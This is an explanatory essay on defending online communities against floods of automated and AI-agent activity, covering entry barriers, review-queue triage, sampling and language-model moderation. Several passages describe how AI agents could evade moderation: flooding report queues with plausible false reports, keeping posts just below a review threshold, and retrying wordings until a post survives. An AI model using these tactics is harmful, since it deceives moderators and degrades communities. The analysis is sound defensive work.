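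Barriers against bots also stop people, and Wikipedia has run an unusually large test of such a barrier. From 14 September 2017 to 14 March 2018, only accounts at least four days old with at least ten edits could create articles in the English edition. Newer users who tried saw a page offering a place to practise, suggestions for other tasks, or a form for writing a draft that a reviewer would have to accept. Wikipedia's *Autoconfirmed article creation trial/Post-trial Research Report* compares the trial's first two months with earlier years.

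Far less unsuitable material reached the encyclopedia, and administrators deleted significantly fewer articles a day. The trial did not seem to deter many newcomers. An average of 151,000 people registered each month, compared with 153,600 in 2016, and new accounts were about as active in their first 30 days as before. The share still editing in their fifth week was 3.3%, up from 2.8% in the same season of earlier years, though the researchers weren't sure the trial was the reason.

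Many new accounts never try to create an article, so these averages could hide harm to the people the rule stopped. The newcomers who wrote drafts are a better group to examine. Of these, 4.6% stayed, compared with 5.2% of draft writers in 2015 and 2016. But many of the later draft writers would previously have created an article directly, and the researchers found no significant change when they compared them with all earlier newcomers who had either written a draft or created an article directly.

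Much of the reviewing moved to drafts, and the number of drafts waiting for review grew faster than in any earlier period the researchers had data for. The queue of unreviewed articles, which held more than 14,000 when the trial began, shrank considerably, but mostly during a special volunteer effort from mid-December through January. It was roughly stable for long periods before and after that effort.

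Most worryingly, only about 1.2% of pages started as drafts became articles. Many of the rest were surely hopeless, but deletions of drafts rose much less than the number of drafts, which suggests that a good deal of harmless work was left in draft. Drafts also attract fewer collaborators than articles, so newcomers have to work out more by themselves. Earlier Wikimedia research, summarised in infoDOCKET's *Research Report Looks at Wikipedia Article Creation Trends* (2014), found that nearly all articles that had begun as drafts survived. Yet steering newcomers towards drafts appeared to have substantially reduced the number of successful articles they produced, presumably because of the backlog.

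When the trial ended, the old rules returned while editors debated the results. Kudpung (2018), in *ACTRIAL wrap-up*, wrote that reviewers soon noticed a large increase in unsuitable pages and a growing backlog. He had campaigned for the trial and gives no figures, but the return of these problems is decent evidence that the trial rule had been working. Editors made the rule permanent with 88.8% support (The Signpost, 2018).

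### Requiring an account

A rule that contributors must have an account sounds much milder, but it can cost more. Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, studied 136 wikis on Wikia, a hosting company now called Fandom, mostly about games, television and similar subjects. Each had let people edit without an account and then suddenly stopped. The researchers compared each wiki with itself over the eight weeks before and after the change, and allowed for whatever trend it was already on. Their model gives these weekly figures for a typical wiki:

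| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits that someone later reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The rule kept out most bad edits, but the wiki lost about six good ones for each bad one it avoided. Hill and Shaw report seven, apparently because they counted all the missing edits. If volunteers spent 30 seconds checking each edit, then each week the rule would save them two hours and the wiki would lose 208 edits that nobody had objected to.

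Some of the missing edits would have come from people who already had accounts. The number of their edits that stayed fell by about 37%, although the only new requirement for them was to log in. Hill and Shaw explain this drop by suggesting that unregistered edits, even poor ones, prompt regular members to correct or extend them. The increase in new accounts is less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant when the analysis excludes the largest wikis.

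The study had no comparison group of similar wikis that kept unregistered editing. Administrators also chose when to make the change, so other events at the time may have affected the results, though the results barely changed when the researchers excluded administrators' own edits. A Wikimedia experiment had a similar result. *Value of IP Editing* reports that asking people to register before editing, without requiring it, tripled registrations but lowered overall productivity by 25%. The loss was 15% when the page made it clearer that people could continue without an account.

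The wikis in Hill and Shaw's study were not overloaded, and only one edit in 31 was reverted. The tradeoff is different during a flood of bad edits. Suppose a script adds 5,000 bad edits a week without logging in. If it can't register accounts, requiring one prevents more than 5,000 bad edits and loses 208 good ones, which is clearly worthwhile. If it can register, the wiki loses the good edits and still gets the bad ones. An account requirement is therefore more useful as a temporary defence against simple scripts than as a permanent one against AI agents, many of which can fill in a registration form.

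Holding edits for approval turns away fewer people than a strict entry rule, because anyone can still contribute. Tran and colleagues studied FlaggedRevs on 17 Wikipedias and found that the number of bad edits readers saw fell sharply. They also found some evidence that people without accounts took part less, but the effects on the amount and quality of contributions were moderate at most. Approval protects readers from bad edits nearly as well as a strict entry rule does, but it doesn't reduce reviewers' work when edits flood in.

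### Vouching for contributors

Everyone who proposes a change on GitHub already has an account, so some open-source projects now also ask for a personal introduction. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created Ghostty, released Vouch, a tool that lets a project keep a list of people its maintainers trust and automatically close pull requests from anyone else. A newcomer first explains what they want to do, and a maintainer who likes the answer adds them to the list. Maintainers can also denounce someone, and projects can use one another's lists.

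Suppose 60 strangers a week each want to send a pull request that takes 20 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take 20 hours. If the maintainers first spend three minutes reading an introduction from each person, then accept ten people and review their changes, they spend three hours on introductions and three hours and 20 minutes on reviews. They save time by turning away the other 50 people. Some of those people may have had a good fix but written a poor introduction, whereas an agent can write an appealing one.

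Projects can also be wrong to trust a contributor with a long record of useful work. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in xz, a widely used compression tool. The contributor responsible had spent more than two years doing useful work and winning the maintainer's confidence. If projects share their lists of trusted and denounced contributors, one project's mistake can spread to several others, admitting a malicious contributor or excluding an innocent one.

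Other projects restrict who may propose changes. The drawing library tldraw announced in January 2026 that it would automatically close pull requests from outsiders. GitHub has since let maintainers turn pull requests off or limit them to collaborators indefinitely, not just for six months. With these restrictions, reviewers no longer have to check strangers' code. Outsiders can still report bugs, but the project loses their fixes and one of its main ways of finding new maintainers.

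Reddit checks far fewer people. In March 2026 its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that the site would ask an account to confirm that a human was behind it only if its behaviour looked automated, and would label bots that their operators had declared. He explained that the company wanted to confirm that there was a person without finding out who it was.

Checking only suspicious accounts reduces the harm from mistakes. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 accounts are undeclared bots, and the detection software flags 80% of the bots and 2% of the human accounts. It will challenge 4,000 bots and 1,900 people. If Reddit banned every flagged account, it would lose all 1,900 people, but most of them can pass a quick check and carry on. But a quick check, such as a fingerprint on a phone, shows only that somebody was there at that moment. If it takes a minute, one operator could pass it for 50 accounts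 in under an hour and then let bots run them again.

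## Which actions should be reviewed first when most cannot be?

When a flood of automated actions gets past rate limits and entry checks, moderators have to triage them, which means deciding which to review first, which later and which never. The order affects how long each case waits and, if reviewers won't get to everything, which cases nobody checks.

In the earlier example, ten moderators clear 20 posts a minute, and 5,000 spam posts land at once while 15 ordinary posts keep arriving each minute. If the team works in order of arrival, posts wait 125 minutes on average until the backlog is gone. If it could recognise the ordinary posts and always review them first, those would wait about 12 seconds and the spam about 500 minutes. The total waiting time would still be about 2.5 million minutes, because every review takes equally long, so triage only moves the delay onto the spam. This is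 clearly better on a forum that hides posts until somebody approves them. On a forum that publishes first, it would leave thousands of spam posts up for hours, so the moderators should probably review the spam first.

### The cμ rule

Cases also differ in how long they take to review. Let c be the harm done by leaving a case waiting for another minute, and μ the number of such cases a reviewer could finish in a minute, so a five-minute case has a μ of 1/5. Under the cμ rule, reviewers take the case with the highest c × μ first.

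Suppose one post does 10 units of harm a minute and takes five minutes to review, while a second does 3 units a minute and takes one minute. Dividing harm per minute by review time gives scores of 2 and 3, so the moderator reviews the second post first, although it does less harm per minute. The second post does 3 units of harm before its review ends, and the first, whose review ends after six minutes, does 60, for a total of 63. In the opposite order, the first post does 50 and the second does 18, for a total of 68.

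The same comparison proves the rule for a list of any length. Take two neighbouring cases, A and B, with review times s_A and s_B. Putting A first makes B wait s_A longer, which adds c_B × s_A to the total cost. Putting B first adds c_A × s_B. A should therefore go first if c_A × s_B > c_B × s_A, or equivalently if c_A/s_A > c_B/s_B. Since μ is 1/s, these ratios are the cμ scores. Any list that isn't in order of score contains two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the total cost.

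The rule needs a number for c, which is partly a value judgement. Meta's *Hard Questions* (2018) defines a post's total impact as its views multiplied by the impact of each view. Views are easy to count, but Meta conceded that it could not compare different kinds of harm numerically, only categorise and prioritise them. Moderators can at least check how much their ranking depends on their guess at c. In the example, the more harmful post would go first if its harm were rated above 15 a minute instead of 10.

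### When the classifier mislabels cases

Moderators usually don't know what kind of case is waiting until they review it, so they have to rely on a classifier's prediction when choosing what to review. Lee and colleagues studied a reviewer who works close to full capacity and picks cases by their predicted class, although the true class determines how long each review takes and how much harm a delay does.

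A corrected version of the cμ rule uses the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often posts of each true class receive each label. Combined with how common each class is, the table gives the mix of true classes among posts with the same label. The corrected rule scores each label's posts by their average cost and average review time.

Suppose a real threat costs 20 a minute and takes four minutes to review, for a score of 5. A scam link costs 3 and takes one minute, for a score of 3. Posts labelled as threats therefore seem to come first. But perhaps only one in ten of them is a threat, and the rest are jokes that do no harm and take a minute each. The average cost is then 2, the average time is 1.3 minutes and the score is about 1.5. If nine in ten posts labelled as scams really are scams, and the others are harmless and just as quick to review, that pile scores 2.7 and should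 go first. (The order reverses again if a threat costs more than about 35 a minute, and many people would put it far higher.)

Lee and colleagues proved that as a queue approaches full capacity, the corrected rule does at least as well as any other way of ordering cases with the same classifier. The proof assumes that the harm from delay rises faster the longer a case waits. They also simulated a queue of real online comments, divided into ten classes by toxicity and by which of five groups the comment mentioned. The classifier was right 88% of the time on average, but only 55% of the time in its worst class. Compared with treating the classifier's labels as correct, the corrected rule reduced the extra harm from not knowing the true classes by about 30%. The researchers invented the review times and the amount of harm from delay, so the gain on a real site could be quite different.

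Accuracy was a poor guide to which classifier to use. The researchers made 500 versions of their classifier, and among those with 80% to 85% accuracy, the harm from delay varied by up to 15% to 20%. Some less accurate versions did better than more accurate ones. This makes sense because every mistake lowers accuracy equally, but sending a joke to the front of the queue wastes a minute, while sending a threat to the back may leave it up for hours.

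The correction also depends on the mix of cases staying the same. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that breaking news or a coordinated flood can change it. In the example, if a raid raised the share of real threats in the "threat" pile from a tenth to a half, the pile's score would rise to 4 and it should be reviewed first, but a team still using last week's table would review it second.

### When nobody knows how many people will see a post

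Moderators can't know in advance how many people will see a post. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can be better to wait and find out.

In their example, one text post and one video arrive in each period, and the reviewer has time for only one case. An unreviewed text post causes 2 units of harm in each of five periods, or 10 in total. An unreviewed video causes 3 units in its first period. After that, half of the videos attract no more viewers and cause no more harm, while the other half go viral and cause 6 units in each of the next four periods.

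A new video does more harm right now than a text post, and its expected total harm is also higher, at 15. A reviewer who ranks cases by either figure will always take the new video and never reach a text post, which allows 10 units of harm per period. Half of those reviews go to videos that were about to lose their audience anyway. The reviewer could instead leave every new video for one period, review it if it goes viral, and otherwise take the new text post. Each video would then do 3 units of harm, and half of the text posts would do 10, for an average of 8 per period.

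The paper's scheduling rule generalises this by assigning a value to a review, equal to the harm that one more review would prevent. In the example the value is 10, because an extra review would go to a text post. A case's score is its harm in the current period plus its expected later harm, but the later harm is capped at the value of a review, since the reviewer could still step in then. A viral video scores 16, a new text post 10 and a new video 8, which gives the better order.

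Gocmen and colleagues proved that the gap in cost between their rule and the best possible one grows at most roughly with the square root of the system's size. On an overloaded platform, total cost grows in proportion to size. If the platform becomes 100 times larger, total cost grows about 100-fold but the gap grows at most about tenfold, so it becomes a much smaller share of the total.

They tested a simplified version on the daily views of 14,041 YouTube videos, in a simulation where reviewers could check between 1% and 20% of the videos in the queue. They compared it with three other rules:

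| Rule | What it ranks by | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | The chance that the post breaks the rules | Used at LinkedIn |
| Velocity | That chance × views in the last period | Used at Meta |
| Predicted views | That chance × all expected future views | Considered in work on Meta's review system |

The new rule led to at least 3.6% fewer views of violating videos than either rule that takes views into account. It could also match their results with 11% to 20% fewer reviews. The percentage reduction in reviews is larger because reviewers check the most damaging videos first, so the last reviews of the day prevent few views and a team can skip many of them.

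The view counts were real, but the researchers assigned each video's chance of breaking the rules at random, so the average chance was 50% and popular videos were no more likely to break them than obscure ones. The improvement was smaller in simulated data for online ads. A version given the future view counts did much better than the others, which suggests that better forecasts of views would help more than further refinements to the ranking.

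Small forums can use the same idea without a forecast. A moderator can leave a doubtful post that has had only three readers in an hour, and look again if it starts to attract replies. Leaving a post that contains someone's home address would be a mistake, because even one reader could do serious harm.

### When the model learns only from what people review

The classifiers behind these rankings learn from moderators' decisions. A post that nobody reviews adds no training data, so an early mistake about which posts to skip can last indefinitely.

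Lykouris and Weng show how this happens in a simulation with text posts and videos. Half of the texts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but the model starts without this information. Texts stay visible ten times as long as videos, so the system estimates a greater benefit from reviewing them and lets more of them into the queue. The reviewer takes the next case from whichever type has more posts waiting, which is always texts because they arrive faster than the reviewer can clear them. About 38,000 videos arrive during the run, and the reviewer sees none of them. With no evidence that videos are harmful, the model leaves them all up.

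This system already favored unfamiliar types when it decided what to send for review, but reviewers might never reach those posts in the queue. Lykouris and Weng add a second queue for posts whose type the model is still unsure how to classify. It holds one post at a time, and the reviewer always takes that post first. In the simulation, the model soon learned that videos were mostly harmful.

They also proved a limit on how much more harm such a system causes than an idealised one that reviews admitted posts without delay. Over a long enough run, the extra harm per period grows roughly with the square root of the time posts stay visible. With fixed cut-offs, it can grow in proportion to that time. If posts stay visible for 100 times as long, the extra harm may therefore grow tenfold instead of a hundredfold. The proof assumes that reviewers are always right, and the simulations used only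 synthetic data.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trap for language models that pass some of their answers to a human expert. The system uses the model's confidence to decide whether to accept an answer, and it gets no feedback on the answers it accepts. If the model is right 60% of the time at a certain level of confidence, there is a 22% chance that the first three answers an expert checks at that level will all be right. A system that relies only on this record will estimate the model's accuracy at that level as 100% and stop asking the expert, so it will never get the feedback needed to correct the estimate.

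Saketos and colleagues therefore assume that the model is about as unreliable as the evidence allows. For a run of 50,000 questions, their formula guarantees an accuracy of only about 1% after three correct answers out of three, and about 88% after 100 out of 100. The system keeps consulting the expert until the model's record is long enough, though it consults less when the expert's queue is long. They tested it on mathematics and medical questions, not moderation, but moderators face the same problem whenever a filter's approvals go unchecked.

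### Edit scores on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's patrollers have for years used a classifier to help choose which edits to review first. A machine-learning service called ORES estimates how likely each edit is to be damaging, and a tool called RCFilters highlights high-scoring edits in the list of recent changes. Patrollers still decide what to revert.

Without scores, patrollers tend to judge an edit partly by who made it. A handbook for Wikipedia editors advises them to "consider the source", since newcomers and people without accounts cause more of the damage. This saves time, but patrollers give innocent newcomers extra scrutiny and may overlook bad edits by established members.

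TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2020), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, tested whether the flags change this, using data from 23 language editions between January 2019 and March 2020. RCFilters flags an edit when its score passes a fixed and fairly arbitrary threshold, so edits just above and just below the threshold are almost the same, except that patrollers see a flag on those above. If patrollers revert many more of the edits just above it, the flag is probably the reason.

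Patrollers did revert flagged edits more often, and the increase was greatest for established editors. This is probably because patrollers were already checking newcomers' edits closely, so flags added little information there but drew attention to established editors' edits that patrollers would otherwise have skipped. The flags therefore made treatment more equal mainly by exposing established editors to more scrutiny. This doesn't show that newcomers had fewer edits reverted.

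Other editors were also less likely to undo a revert if the original edit had been flagged. This suggests that the extra reverts were mostly justified, though some editors may have been reluctant to contradict the software. TeBlunthuis and colleagues call the relationship between flagging and fairness "complex and contingent" because the effect depended on which signs of trustworthiness they looked at. The method also provides little evidence about edits with scores far from the thresholds.

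### How Meta ranks cases

Meta's reviewers once worked through reports in chronological order. The company switched to ranking them by potential harm, whether a user or its software found the post, according to Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020). The software also groups identical reports so that reviewers don't judge the same thing repeatedly. Posts about terrorism and suicide are among those reviewed first, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*.

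Meta lists three main factors in the ranking: how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break the rules. Their product would be close to c in the cμ rule, the expected harm from another minute's delay. Review time is not one of the three, although the cμ rule would put a video that takes 30 seconds to check far ahead of an equally dangerous one that takes ten minutes.

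Including the speed of sharing makes a large difference to which posts are reviewed first. Suppose one post has a 90% chance of breaking the rules and gets ten views an hour, while another has a 30% chance and gets 10,000. LinkedIn's rule would put the first post ahead, but each hour of delay leads to an expected nine views of violating material from the first post and 3,000 from the second.

### Cases that never reach the front

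Any ranking can leave the lowest cases waiting forever. Suppose the ten moderators can review 20 posts a minute but receive 25, 18 of them high priority. They review all 18 and two of the other seven, so after eight hours 2,400 low-priority posts are waiting. If high-priority posts rise to 20 a minute, the moderators have no time for low-priority ones.

Some of these cases matter a lot to the people involved. If a filter mistakenly hides a newcomer's first post, each minute of delay does little harm, but the newcomer may give up on the forum. A common remedy is to raise a case's priority as it waits. If a case's score is its weight multiplied by its waiting time, a case with a tenth of the usual weight still reaches the front after waiting ten times as long.

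Ageing suits hidden posts and appeals, because somebody is still waiting for the answer. It works badly for public posts, since most have lost their audience by the time they reach the front of the queue. It also doesn't solve a permanent shortage of reviewers, because the team in the example still receives five more posts a minute than it can review. Closing the oldest cases and telling their authors that nobody had looked at them would be more honest than leaving them in the queue.

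### Mass false reporting

A queue that ranks posts by number of reports is open to abuse. TeBlunthuis and colleagues note that disgruntled users can coordinate their reports to overwhelm moderators or to target people they disagree with.

Suppose 200 accounts each report 25 acceptable posts, choosing them so that 500 posts get ten reports each. All 500 go to the front of the queue, and reviewing them takes the ten moderators 25 minutes. If the accounts do this every half hour, they use up 83% of the team's time without breaking any posting limit. AI agents make this easier because they can write a different, plausible explanation for each report.

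Moderators can weaken the attack by tracking how often each member's reports are upheld. After the first wave, each of the 200 accounts has 25 rejected reports and none upheld, so its later reports can go to the back of the queue. Slashdot, a technology forum, used a similar method for its moderators. It let members rate moderation decisions, and moderators whose decisions others disputed did not get their powers again.

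The operator can respond by opening new accounts or by building a good record with reports of obvious spam. If reports from new accounts carry little weight, each wave of reports takes more preparation, but a real newcomer who reports a threat also waits longer. A forum could review every report of a threat, whoever sent it, but attackers would then presumably file false reports of threats. Software flags may be harder to manipulate this way, as TeBlunthuis and colleagues suggest, because they don't depend on how many people complain.

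### Agents that stay below the threshold

Anyone who can guess the threshold for review can try to stay under it. Suppose a forum reviews posts that have at least a 50% chance of breaking the rules. An agent that writes 100 posts that each have a 30% chance of breaking them will do so about 30 times, and moderators won't see any of the posts. If the site hides flagged posts immediately, the agent may not need to guess the threshold, because it can try different wordings until one stays up.

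Adding up the scores for each account would catch this agent. Its 100 posts come to 30 expected violations, compared with two for a member who writes 100 posts with a 2% chance each. But an operator can spread the posts over 50 accounts, so that each account has less than one expected violation.

Totals also fail when no single action is wrong. An agent might make 40 small edits to a company's article that are each defensible but together turn it into an advertisement. A classifier that scores one edit at a time can't detect this, however accurate it is. Somebody has to compare the article before and after, which takes much longer than checking an edit. Moderators could reserve this comparison for accounts that have made many changes to the same page.

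Random checks make it harder for an agent to avoid review by keeping its posts below a threshold. If moderators also review a random 2% of the posts below the threshold, they have an 87% chance of checking at least one of the agent's 100 posts and about a 45% chance of checking at least one of the 30 that break the rules.

### Estimating what everyone missed

A random sample is also the only reliable way to find out how much a triage system misses. Suppose a forum receives 20,000 posts in a day. Its software flags 1,000, and moderators find that 600 of those break the rules. They know that 60% of the flags were right, but they don't know how many of the other 19,000 posts break the rules.

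The team could check 500 of the 19,000, chosen at random, which takes just over four hours at 30 seconds each. If ten of the 500 break the rules, the estimate is 2%, or 380 missed violations. Because of sampling error, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 180 to 690, so the software would have caught between 46% and 77% of the violations. This is a wide range, but without the sample the team would have no estimate.

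User reports can't replace the sample, because readers report only what they notice and object to. Members of a group that shares scam links or abuse may never report one another.

Meta uses similar random samples to measure prevalence. In its *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022), Meta describes prevalence as the likelihood that someone sees violating content the company missed, and considers it the best measure of how safe the platform is.

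Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) justifies counting this way on the grounds that, in some cases, posts nobody detected or reported cause more harm than slow removals do.

Prevalence counts views instead of posts, which can change the result completely. Suppose a forum has missed 11 harmful posts, ten with ten views each and one with 10,000 views that did nearly all the damage. A sample of posts will mostly find the ones with ten views, but in a sample of views, about 99% of the harmful views will be of the most-viewed post.

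Simple random samples often miss rare violations. If one unflagged post in 10,000 contains a serious threat, there is a 95% chance that a sample of 500 contains none. Moderators can find more by sampling more heavily where they expect violations. Suppose 1,000 of the 19,000 unflagged posts have scores just below the threshold. The team could randomly check 250 of those and 250 of the remaining 18,000. Counting each violation found in the first group as four and each one in the second as 72 would still give a fair estimate of the total.

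Lykouris and Weng argue that setting aside reviewers only to label posts wastes capacity, because it can't adapt as the number of arrivals changes. Their method uses fewer reviews for learning, since it stops requesting them once the model is confident about a type of post. But it assumes that the share of harmful posts within each type stays the same. A spammer who switches from videos to text posts would break that assumption, and if the model was already confident about text posts, the method wouldn't request reviews to learn about them. Reviewing a small random sample of posts would eventually reveal the change. It would also give Lee and colleagues' method a fairer confusion matrix, since they acknowledge that one based only on reviewed posts may be biased.

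Ten moderators working eight hours each complete 9,600 reviews a day, so 500 checks take up about 5% of their reviews. The checks are especially needed during a flood, because the mix of posts changes fastest then and the previous week's estimate is least likely to hold. Moderators will still be tempted to skip them, because nearly all the posts in the sample turn out to be fine.

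## Can AI do the moderating?

Ranking changes the order in which moderators see cases, but they still have to decide each one. A language model can make some of those decisions at any hour and much faster than a person. It also makes mistakes, and on a large site even a low error rate affects thousands of posts a day.

### From a written policy to a decision

Older moderation classifiers learn from thousands of labelled posts, so after a rule change somebody has to label new posts and retrain the classifier. A language model can work from the written rules, so moderators change a rule by editing the text. The moderation software sends the model the rules, the post and some context, such as the forum's name or the comment that the post replies to. The software asks for an answer in a fixed form, usually one label from a list and perhaps a short explanation. Depending on the label, it then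 hides the post, leaves it up or passes it to a person.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) divides a policy into descriptions of what is forbidden, the reasons for the rules, and detailed instructions with exceptions. By their count, the policy of Bluesky, a Twitter-like social network, has about 3,000 words and Meta's has more than 26,000. Models given only Bluesky's short descriptions flagged far more posts than human annotators did. Adding the detailed instructions roughly halved the number of flags and made the decisions more accurate, presumably because the models then knew the exceptions.

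Moderators who have never written detailed rules can instead give the model past decisions to imitate. In the same study, Google's Gemini 3.5 did almost as well with past decisions as with detailed rules, but using past decisions took about three times as much time and money.

The researchers also asked models which rules they had relied on. When two models disagreed about a post, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. One might cite the definition of rudeness and the other an exception to it. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but this pattern can show moderators where their rules are ambiguous.

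The main attraction of AI moderation is speed. Gemma 4, a model that anyone can download, checked about 49 posts a minute against Bluesky's full policy, while ten moderators who spend 30 seconds on each post can check 20 a minute. Gemini 3.5 cost up to $49 for 4,000 posts. At that price, a forum with 15 posts a minute would pay about $265 a day, which is cheap for a company but too much for most volunteers.

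### How accurate are the decisions?

Majumdar and colleagues tested the models on Bluesky posts that they had labelled themselves. In a random sample of 1,000 posts, only 27 broke the rules. The published percentages imply roughly these results:

| System | Violations caught, out of 27 | Acceptable posts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | 18 | 15 |
| Gemma 4 | 18 | 25 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 17 | 21 |
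| GPT-5.6 | 16 | 35 |
| Bluesky's own system | 3 | 0 |

Bluesky combines software with human moderators. In this sample, its system flagged nothing wrongly but missed nearly all the violations, while the best language model, Gemini, caught two-thirds of them. Because the sample contained only 27 violations, Gemini's true rate could easily be anywhere from about 48% to 81%. None of the models flagged any posts in a separate set of 1,000 from verified organisations such as news outlets and universities.

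Accuracy also varies by kind of violation. *GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on posts that often broke several rules at once. It scored them with F1, which combines the share of violations a model catches with the share of its flags that are right, and is high only when both are high. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, scored 0.79 when all violations were pooled, so that common ones such as insults counted most, but 0.54 when every category counted equally. The models often missed rarer violations, such as posts about drug abuse or discrimination against disabled people.

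Dong and colleagues also varied the rules by setting. A health forum, for example, may permit questions about sex that another site would remove. The models often failed to adjust, especially when the new rule allowed something they had learned in training to treat as harmful. This is a serious problem for volunteer moderators, because many forums exist in order to have their own rules.

Slurs are similarly difficult, because members of a group may use a slur about themselves without hostility. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) examined such uses of three slurs and found that accuracy depended heavily on the slur. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every one of these uses as harmful. Specialised models did not consistently do better than general ones.

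There is less good evidence on how well AI moderates in different languages. EFF cites leaked documents showing that Meta's older software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. It also cites a 2025 report that found errors and inconsistencies in the labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, which arose partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke those languages. Newer models may do much better, but an overall score can't show how they perform in each language. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), which describes a small moderation model, therefore breaks its results down by language.

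### Why half the flags can be wrong

When violations are rare, most of a model's flags can be wrong even if its error rate is low, as with accusations of using AI. Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 actions a day and 1% of them, or 10,000, break the rules. Suppose also that a model catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It correctly flags 9,500 actions and wrongly flags 9,900 of the other 990,000. About 49% of its 19,400 flags are right, and it misses 500 violations.

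In general, if a share p of actions break the rules, and the model catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

The result depends heavily on p, which is called the base rate. The same model gives very different results on a quieter or more troubled site:

| Actions that break the rules | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right | Violations missed | Time to recheck every flag |
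|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% | 50 | 91 hours |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% | 500 | 162 hours |
| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% | 5,000 | 867 hours |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes, while the number of correct ones grows a hundredfold. A flag is therefore much more likely to be right during a spam flood, provided the model recognises the new spam as well as the old. Moderators could let the model remove posts by itself during the flood and go back to checking its flags afterwards, when they have more time and the flags are less reliable.

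The Bluesky results show the same effect. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemini 3.5 posts that Bluesky had already labelled as violations, 88% of its flags were right, compared with 55% in the random sample. A company that tests its model mainly on suspicious posts can therefore report a higher share of correct flags than users will see in practice.

The model in the example is also better than any model tested on random Bluesky posts. At its measured rates, Gemini would correctly flag about 18,000 posts in a million, wrongly flag 15,000, and miss 9,000 violations.

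### Advising, deciding with appeal and deciding alone

A site can treat the 19,400 flags as advice and have a person make every decision. At 30 seconds each, checking them takes about 162 hours a day, which would occupy about 20 people working eight-hour shifts. Checking all million actions would take 8,333 hours. If the reviewers are always right, no acceptable post comes down, and the only errors left are the 500 violations the model missed.

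Inaccurate AI suggestions can slow human moderators down. Bloomberg journalists interviewed 13 professional moderators in 2025 for The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, and 12 of them said their AI tools made the work harder. Zhanerke Kadenova, who works for a contractor in Kazakhstan, said about 80% of the suggestions were wrong, so "we don't even look at them". A moderator of TikTok videos, who used the name Kevin, estimated that the system failed up to 70% of the time. It once flagged a car's fuel gauge instead of the speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour. He had to correct such errors as well as judge the videos.

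If a correct suggestion saves a moderator 15 seconds and a wrong one adds 15 seconds, a tool that is wrong 70% of the time adds an average of six seconds per case. It saves time only when more than half of its suggestions are right.

The moderators' percentages are personal estimates from 2025, and moderators probably see the hardest cases because software has already handled the easy ones. TikTok told Bloomberg that its use of AI in moderation was at a very early stage. It also said that its moderators were removing 60% fewer shocking or graphic videos because software was handling more of them. Accuracy figures leave out this benefit, which matters because watching such videos can damage people's mental health.

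The site can also act on the model's decisions and have people review only the appeals. This saves far more labour, but in the example the site would remove 9,900 acceptable posts a day. If authors appealed 2.9% of removals, as YouTube's creators did in the spring of 2020, moderators would have 563 appeals a day to review, which would take about five hours at 30 seconds each. Even if every appeal concerned an acceptable post, more than 9,300 wrong removals a day would stand.

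Appeals also take longer than ordinary checks, since someone has to read the author's argument. Michael Nkoko, who moderated for a Meta contractor, told Bloomberg that some of the AI's removals "just didn't make sense". The resulting appeals added to his work while his daily quota stayed the same.

When a model decides alone, nobody checks its decisions unless the site reviews a sample of them. This can happen unintentionally even on a site with an appeals process. If the site hides a post from everyone except the author and doesn't tell the author, which is called shadow-banning, the author has no reason to appeal.

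EFF therefore argues for openness as well as appeals. It wants companies to disclose when and how they use automation, let users explain the context of a post, and audit their systems for bias, particularly in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. It also endorses the Santa Clara Principles, which say companies should automate removals only when they have high confidence in the process. EFF's main concern is freedom of expression, but these measures would also help moderators, because users who know their post was removed can report mistakes that the company would otherwise have to pay someone to find.

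Appeals can't correct every mistake in time. EFF points to automated removals of posts that may have contained evidence of serious crimes. The people who posted them may be unable to appeal, and investigators may never learn that the posts existed.

### Meta's change in 2026

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use AI for more of its rule enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the firms that supply these contractors. Meta had used classifiers for years, but the new systems use large language models.

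Meta said that in early tests, the systems stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught. It also said they found twice as much sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and could work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas its earlier tools covered about 80 languages. Meta promised to introduce a system only after that system had consistently outperformed existing methods, and to keep people involved in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

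In June, heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) summarised a Financial Times report that language models had already replaced half of all human review requests at Meta. For some kinds of content, Meta planned to raise the share to 90% by the end of the year. In the company's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. The Financial Times' sources said Meta wanted savings to help pay for its AI investments, but Meta denied this.

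Some Meta employees thought the company was rolling out AI moderation too fast. They said the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts and that Meta had too few ways to measure the models' performance. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* adds that one insider complained of shadow-bans.

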